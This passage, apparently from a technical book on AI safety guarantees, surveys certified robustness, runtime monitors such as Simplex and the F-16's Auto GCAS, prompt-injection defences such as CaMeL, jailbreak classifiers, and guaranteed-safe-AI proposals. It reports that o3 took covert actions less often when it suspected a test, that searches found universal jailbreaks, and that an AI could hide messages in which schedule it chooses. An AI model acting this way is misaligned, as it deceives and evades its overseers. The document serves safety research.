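| Trained with interval bounds (IBP) | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CC-Dist | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network | 54.8% | 40.4% |

The network in the first row withstood a strong attack on 42 percent of the pictures, compared with 37 percent for AD-CERT. But the verifier could not prove that network robust on any of the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. It proved AD-CERT robust on nearly every picture where the attack had failed. Certified training therefore mainly makes it possible to prove robustness that could otherwise only be observed.

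Networks trained without regard to robustness label more than 95 percent of these pictures correctly, so the guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by about 40 percentage points and still fails to cover most of the pictures. Results are much better at a radius of 2/255, where AD-CERT reaches 79 percent ordinary accuracy and 65 percent certified accuracy.

Progress at the larger radius has almost stopped. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods equally carefully and found only marginal gains since interval-based training was introduced. They also criticise the common practice of choosing a method's settings on the test pictures. Choosing them on separate pictures always gave worse results, so published figures are probably somewhat too high. More training data helps a little. According to *Raising the Bar for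 Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), adding pictures from an image generator raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.8 percent.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives weaker, statistical certificates but works with any classifier. The developer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common label. A small change to the picture hardly changes the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much either. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived the exact radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

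R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. This radius measures distance in the same way as the Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues show that the two are closely related, because smoothing turns any classifier into one with a known Lipschitz constant.

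A radius of 0.64 is small, since changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of 1.74. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so developers usually train the classifier on noisy pictures.

The developer can only estimate the probabilities, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture for 99.9 percent confidence. With those settings, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if all the copies get the same label. The team reached 49 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object and was far too difficult for exact verifiers at the time.

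### Networks that serve as proofs

Engineers can also train a second network whose only purpose is to prove something about the first. Such a network is a certificate, an object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For safety, the usual choice is a barrier function, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). It assigns a number B(s) to every state s of the system. For a system that moves in steps, it must meet three conditions:

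1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system may start.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every state s′ that can follow s.

The value of B starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, the third condition instead requires B to decrease wherever it equals zero.

For the car, a suitable barrier function is the stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle:

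B(d, v) = v²/(2b) − d

B, the stopping distance minus the remaining distance, is at most zero if the car starts with enough room to stop, and positive if the car reaches the obstacle while still moving. Full braking leaves B unchanged, because both distances shrink equally. At constant speed v, B rises by vT over the time T between decisions, but the controller allows constant speed only if B will still be at most zero at the next decision. The third condition therefore holds.

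A Lyapunov function plays the same role for stability. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and decreasing whenever the system moves. Like the decreasing quantity in a liveness proof, it shows that the system eventually reaches that state, or at least gets ever closer to it.

Engineers used to design such functions by hand. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how a learner and a solver can find them together. The learner trains a small network to satisfy the conditions at a sample of states. The solver then searches all states for a violation, using a mathematical model of the system. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its sample and retrains the network. The loop ends when the solver proves that no violation exists.

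Suppose the car's brakes have b = 5, decisions come every second, and the learner proposes B = 2v − d. At 20 metres per second this agrees with the true barrier function. But the solver might return the state v = 30 and d = 60, where the proposed B is zero. After a second of full braking, the car is moving at 25 metres per second and has 32.5 metres left, so B has risen to 17.5. This breaks the third condition and is evidence that B should curve upwards with speed.

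The solver limits the method. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge, because interval bounds are often useless over large regions and general-purpose solvers scale poorly. *Hyperlyve* (2026) speeds up the loop with a verifier that returns many counterexamples at once from across the state space. Its example is a small network for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must balance upright. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids the loop by training on whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid as soon as the total training error reaches zero.

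A model's architecture can also provide a certificate. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes a network that predicts how a system moves and whose output layer makes a Lyapunov function decrease, whatever the network's weights. This guarantees that the predicted motion is stable, but the real system may move differently.

### Turning a network into a program

Developers can use a network to train a program that is easier to verify, then verify that program instead of the network. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They first trained a network to play a game or control a machine, then used it to train a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. They ran the tree, recorded the action the network would have chosen in each situation, and trained the tree on those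 actions, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would do the most harm.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" trains decision trees to imitate neural networks. It proves that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps the system stable when a cart balances a pole. The trees performed as well as the networks they came from, but their inputs were a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, not pictures of the screen.

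In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues extracted Python code from small neural networks. They trained the networks on 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers, simplified each network into a finite-state machine, and searched for formulas that describe the machine. This produced working programs for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to solve by writing code. They tested the programs but did not prove them correct.

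Extraction works if the skill has a short description and the network has learned it. People mostly train networks for tasks where nobody knows such a description. A program that recognised pedestrians as well as a network does might be no shorter or clearer than the network. For tasks that do have short programs, a language model can now often write one directly, as GPT-5.5 did with circuits for the synthesis competition. A checker can then examine the result.

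### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers of large language models also shape a model's behaviour while making it, but without proofs. One method is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with several models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained each one from scratch on 550 billion fragments of text, with or without documents related to biological weapons.

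Their filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two words from a list that a language model compiled from biology papers. The second is a small classifier that checks the flagged documents and lets harmless ones through. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops everything flagged, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

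The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from a public test. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so they removed questions that models could guess from the answer options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in other subjects did not noticeably drop.

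Filtering matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can undo their safeguards with further training. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Circuit breaking, one of the best earlier safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles soon undid it, but did not undo the effect of filtering.

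The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, and did well when a question came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The test measures knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make a weapon.

These results are strong evidence that filtering helps, but filtering does not guarantee that a model lacks the filtered knowledge, in the way that a grammar without a delete command guarantees that the command cannot be produced. A filter can miss documents, and a model may work out missing facts from what remains. Filtering is also better suited to facts that appear in relatively few documents. Examples of lying and manipulation occur throughout human writing, so they are harder to remove, and a model that had never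 seen any might be worse at recognising them.

### Training toward written principles

For behaviour that filtering can't remove, developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a well-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices supply the reward for further training. Human evaluators judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it gave fewer evasive answers.

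Training a model on principles such as "choose the less harmful answer" resembles construction from a specification, but without a proof that each step preserves the specification, as refinement requires. The principles have no exact meaning that a tool could check, and the judge that applies them is itself a learned model. The trained model may also still behave in unwanted ways on requests outside the training sample.

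In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 to recall and reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In 26 kinds of test unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. At that rate, a model would still act covertly about 4,000 times in a million such situations. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the rate in real use may be higher.

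## When does a runtime monitor make an unverified component safe?

After major surgery, some patients control their own morphine by pressing a button on a pump. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump can still be safe if it ignores requests that would add up to a dangerous dose. Sha uses this example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* to argue that a system can safely contain a part nobody has verified, or ever could, if a simple, trusted part limits the harm the unverified one can do.

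Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, proposed in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), is the best-known example of what engineers call runtime assurance. An unverified controller normally runs the system. A monitor watches it and hands control to a simple trusted controller before the system reaches a state that the trusted controller can't keep safe. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

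Sorting a list is Sha's simplest example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a much faster one. They run the fast program first and let it rearrange the items, but not add, change or remove any. A verified checker then goes through the result once to see whether the items are in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list. The final answer is always right, regardless of who or what produced the first attempt.

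A command to a brake or a rudder is harder to check because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking instead whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command takes effect. The Boeing 777 has complex normal flight controls written for that aircraft, and secondary controls based on those of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controls should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controls can handle.

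### How early the monitor must act

Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The trusted controller does only one thing, which is to brake at 5 m/s². It takes half a second to act after the monitor decides to switch, and during that time the unverified controller may still accelerate at 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car first travels

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

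It is then moving at 21 metres per second and needs another

21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore switch before the gap falls to 54.35 metres. A monitor that considered only the braking distance from 20 metres per second would wait until the gap was 40 metres, and the car could hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

If the monitor checks the gap only every tenth of a second, the car may pass the limit just after a check. The worst-case delay is then 0.6 seconds, and the monitor has to switch at 57.3 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to design such a switching rule, in which engineers work out the states from which the trusted controller can recover, then subtract a margin for how much the system can change in one time step.

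Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a state can obey the safety rule and still be unsafe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. To act before that point, a monitor needs three things:

1. It must be able to measure the danger. Here it needs the gap and the speed. If the sensors detect obstacles only within 40 metres, the monitor can guarantee a stop only at speeds up to about 16.7 metres per second.
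2. A safe fallback must exist. Standing still is usually safe for a car, though not on a railway crossing. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in a safe circle, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.
3. There must be time to reach the fallback. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 83.75 metres, and a monitor that still switches at 54.35 metres acts too late.

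Sha adds that the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the trusted controller, or keep them from running on time.

For the car, a short formula gives all the states from which braking still works. For most systems, finding these states is the hard part, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this difficulty limits how good the switching rule can be. Engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, for example with a barrier function, but for complicated systems the calculated region is often much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes too early. The monitor can also simulate the fallback repeatedly during operation, each time from the current state. This is usually feasible, but the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

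The fallback itself does not always need a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design in which the fallback controller proposes a complete plan at every step. The system carries out the unverified controller's next command only if a checker confirms that the plan would be safe to follow afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used this design to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s whose neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

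### An aviation standard for unverified components

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies the idea to unmanned aircraft. It lets manufacturers use functions, including learned ones, that have not gone through DO-178C or a similar process. The monitor, the switch, the recovery functions and the part that checks incoming sensor data must all reach the level of assurance that the hazard analysis requires.

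Designers must also work out where the arrangement protects the aircraft:

coverage = conditions the monitor covers ∩ conditions the recovery functions cover

The symbol ∩ means that both must apply, and the manufacturer may use the system only under those conditions. Timing calculations must include everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM also recommends an explicit limit on false alarms and measures against rapid switching back and forth.

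It warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed component. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the monitor and the fallback together fail once in every 10,000 times the aircraft needs them. The aircraft then gets into danger about once in ten million hours if the unverified component has to be overridden once in 1,000 hours, but once in 10,000 hours if it has to be overridden every hour.

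With a runtime monitor, manufacturers can update the unverified function after certification with little new approval work, because the safety argument does not depend on that function. This would be a great advantage for learned components, although EASA does not let a backup lower their software level.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

ASTM's first example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16 fighters, where the unverified component is the pilot. Fighter pilots can pass out in a tight turn or lose their sense of which way is up. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity (5g). If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, carries out the manoeuvre and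 returns control once the way ahead is clear.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, the cause of 75 percent of F-16 deaths. The 98 percent figure is the developer's own, but the individual rescues are convincing because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered unaided. Air Combat Command, which operates most of the Air Force's fighters,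 reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate of at most about 0.2 percent under similar conditions.

The system's success also depended on not disturbing pilots. Its developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from this that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They also gave pilots an off switch and blocked the system during landings, refuelling and whenever a supporting subsystem failed.

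A monitor can fail because it can't measure the danger, as one did in a crash in December 2020. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes how an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night in cloud over Michigan and flew into the ground. His aircraft lacked Auto GCAS but had a simpler system that warns the pilot when the height above the ground falls to what the aircraft would lose in a 4g pull-up, plus a buffer. This calculation resembles the one for the car, but the system gets the height from a radar on the underside of the aircraft, which can't track the ground when the aircraft is in an extreme position. The aircraft was in such positions until impact, so the system never warned him.

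At 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive, the pilot would have had time to recover, because an immediate 7g pull-up would have used about 2,000 feet of altitude. Even so, Auto GCAS might not have saved him, because his aircraft had lost its GPS signal.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, some of which may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposed a monitor, called a shield, that blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

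A tool synthesises the shield from a safety property and a simplified model of the environment, by solving the same kind of game as for the arbiter. The shield permits every action after which the system can still avoid a violation, whatever the environment does.

One of their examples is a water tank with a valve. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve raises the level by up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield must then forbid opening the valve when the level is above 94 litres. A level of 95 litres is harmless in itself, but if the valve opens at that point, the tank could overflow before the valve can close.

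The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose freely and replace an unsafe choice. Either way, the learner never violates the safety property, however badly it has learned, as long as the shield's model includes everything the environment can do. The shield does not make the learner good at its task, so a shielded robot may be safe but never move.

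Bettina Könighofer and colleagues review this research in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In traffic, hardly any action is safe against everything other drivers might do, so a shield that allowed only safe actions would leave the car almost no choices. Probabilistic shields block only actions that are much more likely to cause an accident than the safest one available. This makes shields useful in many more situations, but it replaces a guarantee of no accidents with a probability, which still depends on the model of the environment. Such models are hard to obtain for complicated environments, which soon have too many states for exact methods.

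### Small kernels around large programs

Monitoring is easier if the untrusted component can affect the outside world only by sending requests to the monitor. Dongseok Jang, Zachary Tatlock and Sorin Lerner used this idea in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (2012) for Quark, a web browser that displays pages with WebKit, an existing browser engine with about a million lines of code. They left WebKit unverified, ran each tab in a sandbox that lets it communicate only with a kernel of under 1,000 lines, and proved security properties of the kernel in Coq.

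Suppose a malicious page takes complete control of a games site's tab and requests the user's bank cookies. The kernel has a record of the tab's site, so it refuses the request. The proofs show that tabs can't interfere with each other, that cookies stay with their own sites, and that the address bar shows the right address. A hijacked tab can still show false information or misuse data from its own site, and the guarantees rely on the operating system's sandbox.

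Huang and colleagues put the effort for the Quark browser at 0.83 person-years, a small fraction of what seL4 took. Quark took about 24 percent longer than plain WebKit to load popular sites and left out some features that ordinary browsers support.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which applies a similar design to language-model agents. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one text, so it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

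CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a set of rules before every action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who has changed the notes can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the notes. The attacker may still get the second model to return a false address. But before sending the document, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is allowed to see it. If not, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

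On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that includes office work, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an agent without any defence. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much model input and output. These drawbacks are moderate for a design that rules out a whole class of attacks, regardless of their wording.

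CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions and data flows. If an attacker plants a false statement in an email and the user asks for a summary, the summary may repeat it. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who must approve many actions may stop reading what they approve. Unlike Quark's kernel, CaMeL's interpreter has no machine-checked proof.

### The three conditions for text

Quark's kernel compares site names and CaMeL's interpreter compares recipients with permissions, so both can check their rules exactly. A rule like "don't help anyone make a poison" can't be checked this way, because the danger depends on who is asking and why. Several harmless answers may also add up to a dangerous one. The monitor therefore has to be a learned model too. It will miss some dangerous text and block some harmless text, and nobody can prove how often.

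Vehicles and robots have a similar problem when the monitor depends on a neural network to recognise its surroundings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Simplex around large general-purpose models in such machines. The perception component would describe the scene explicitly, for example as objects and positions, and report "unknown" when it is unsure, so that the monitor doesn't treat a guess as a fact. This helps with obstacles, which have positions and speeds, but it is much less clear what the monitor would measure to detect harmful advice.

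A chatbot can almost always refuse as a fallback, but an agent can't always stop safely. If it stops halfway through moving a company's database, it may leave both the old and new versions unusable. Engineers can create a fallback by having the agent work on a copy or keep a record that lets them undo each step.

Time is also less of a problem than in a car. A chatbot's answer harms nobody until someone reads it, so the provider can hold it back until the monitor has finished. But users expect to see the words as the model produces them, and the provider can't take back what they have already read. An agent's commands can wait for a check before they run, which matters most for actions like sending an email or a payment.

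A chatbot thus meets two of the conditions more easily than a fighter aircraft, but fails the one about measuring danger. Attackers also study the chatbot's monitor and look for gaps, a problem that terrain does not pose for an aircraft's monitor.

### How well learned monitors work

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for monitors of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, mainly concerning chemical and biological weapons. The output classifier evaluates each answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor in which a monitor that needs little compute screens every exchange, using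 the model's internal signals among other inputs. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together.

| | Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic caused by the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Attacks by people | About 3,700 hours | About 1,700 hours |
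| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

In an automated test with 10,000 artificial attacks, 86 percent succeeded against the model alone and 4.4 percent against the model with the 2025 classifiers. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The 2026 system refuses far less and costs far less, with no apparent loss of protection. People made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness.

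Even with a very low rate of false refusals, a monitor can refuse more harmless requests than it catches real ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, and the monitor detects 95 percent of them. In a million conversations, it would stop nine or ten such attempts and wrongly refuse about 500 harmless requests at the 2026 rate. Pilots would have switched Auto GCAS off if it had given about 50 false alarms for every real one. For a chatbot this ratio seems acceptable, because a wrong refusal usually does the user little harm and a missed weapon request could lead to deaths.

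The detection figures are harder to interpret. One success in 198,000 random attempts would mean a failure rate below about 1 in 40,000, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The search triggered the classifiers a very large number of times before it succeeded, so a provider that also looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations might be able to stop it.

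## Could a frontier AI system be built to carry a safety guarantee?

Learned monitors make a chatbot's harmful answers rarer, but nobody can prove how rare. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get a guarantee without understanding the frontier model itself. A separate program would have to show that each of the model's outputs was acceptable before that output could affect the world.

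A safety guarantee for a frontier AI system requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model, and gives a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Pnueli and colleagues proposed much the same for compilers, but a compiler's output only has to match the source program, while an AI system's plan has to be safe in the world. The world model therefore becomes part of the trusted base, and most of the dispute over the proposal is about whether anyone can build a good enough one.

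### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales have different lengths, so a Level 5 world model and a Level 5 verifier are not equally strong.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgments by a group of people | Improvised tests |
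| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
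| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
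| 8 | – | – | The same, with a limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifiers at Level 8 or above to be strong enough. On these scales, Constitutional AI has a Level 2 specification, because a language model interprets the written principles. The ACAS Xu proofs combine a Level 3 specification with a Level 9 verifier, but have no world model.

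One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list everything a person might do instead of predicting their behaviour. The verifier would then have to show that the plan is acceptable in every case.

### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

A gatekeeper is the trusted part of such a system, which lets a plan through only if it comes with a valid certificate. Balancing an electricity grid is a suitable task for one. Supply must match demand at every moment, and if it falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Britain. The work could go like this:

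1. An AI system receives the forecasts for the next day and proposes a schedule for power stations and batteries, together with a certificate that the schedule is safe.
2. The gatekeeper checks the certificate against the world model and the specification.
3. If the certificate is valid, the schedule takes effect. Otherwise the AI system tries again, and if it keeps failing, the operators use their ordinary scheduling software.
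4. During the day, a monitor compares measurements with the world model's predictions and switches to a backup controller if they disagree.

The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and every line to stay within its capacity, even after a power station or a line fails. To check this, the world model has to include at least:

- demand in each region, and how wrong the forecast can be
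- wind and solar output in different weather
- how much each power station can produce and how quickly it can change its output
- the capacity of every line, and where the power flows if one fails
- the energy stored in batteries and reservoirs
- the equipment that disconnects generators automatically, and which failures can happen together

Suppose the forecast for one hour is 30 gigawatts of demand, give or take 1, and 8 gigawatts of wind power, give or take 1.5. The largest power station supplies 1.2 gigawatts. In the worst case, demand is high, the wind is weak and the largest station fails, so the schedule needs a reserve of

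1 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 3.7 gigawatts

If the AI system finds a cheaper schedule with a reserve of 3 gigawatts, the gatekeeper rejects it and can return this worst case as a counterexample.

The reserve must also act quickly. Spinning generators store energy that slows a fall in frequency. If the grid suddenly loses P gigawatts and the generators store E gigawatt-seconds, the frequency at first falls by

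50 × P / (2E) hertz per second

With P = 1.2 and E = 200, the frequency falls by 0.15 hertz per second. Batteries that respond after two seconds stop the fall at 49.7 hertz. If the schedule replaces half of the spinning generators with solar panels, which store no such energy, the frequency falls twice as fast and reaches 49.4 hertz by the time the batteries respond. This schedule would pass if the world model left out the spinning generators.

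Real grids have failed in ways that a plausible world model could leave out. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England, and an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators disconnected within moments. Britain's reserve covered the loss of the largest single source but not their combined loss, and more than a million customers lost power. A gatekeeper whose world model included only single failures could have approved that day's schedule.

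A schedule can satisfy the specification and still serve another purpose. An AI system that chooses among 1,024 equally acceptable schedules can hide ten bits of information in its choice, perhaps as a message to another AI system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. For the grid, the gatekeeper could demand the cheapest safe schedule and settle ties by a fixed rule, although proving that no cheaper safe schedule exists may be much harder than proving one schedule safe. A commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that the time an AI system takes to answer can also carry information.

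### Proof as the only path to control

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a sufficiently intelligent adversary to find every weakness, so they think safeguards that only make harm unlikely will eventually fail. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that harm should be made physically impossible, because even the most intelligent AI can't break the laws of physics.

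A safety guarantee would have to cover hardware as well as software. On an ordinary computer, a program can sometimes change data it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells, which disturbs the electric charges in the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with simple chips and sensors whose properties are proved from physics, including that they reveal any tampering. Larger systems would combine these parts, and the hardware would run only programs that come with a proof that they obey its rules. Near-term uses could include AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

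Their argument shows why testing is inadequate against a very capable adversary, but not that proof will be adequate. WPA2's handshake had been proved secure, but attackers broke it through a step that the proof's model left out. An adversary able to find every weakness would look for such gaps too. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro makes the more cautious claim that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe.

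Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others. It says there may be other routes to a guarantee, such as extracting a readable program from a network and proving that program safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model will often be simpler to write than such a program, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

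### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to make an AI system safe by giving it no goals to pursue in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but does not act. One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to calculate the probability that a statement is true.

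Such a system could also act as a gatekeeper for AI agents, by estimating the probability that a proposed action does harm. If T stands for a theory and D for the data so far, that probability is

P(harm) = sum over all theories T of P(T given D) × P(harm if T is true)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 98 percent and predicts a 0.1 percent chance of harm, while a second has a probability of 2 percent and predicts a 90 percent chance. The weighted average is about 1.9 percent, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 5 percent would allow the action. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is 90 percent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) therefore bounds the risk using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

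The mathematical result depends on having the correct probabilities for the theories, and no computer can come close to calculating them exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how neural networks can approximate them, and the approximations should improve with more computation. The guarantee therefore holds in the limit of unlimited computation, and a developer who stops after a finite time may not know how large the remaining error is. A Scientist AI would also need a definition of harm, even if it worked perfectly.

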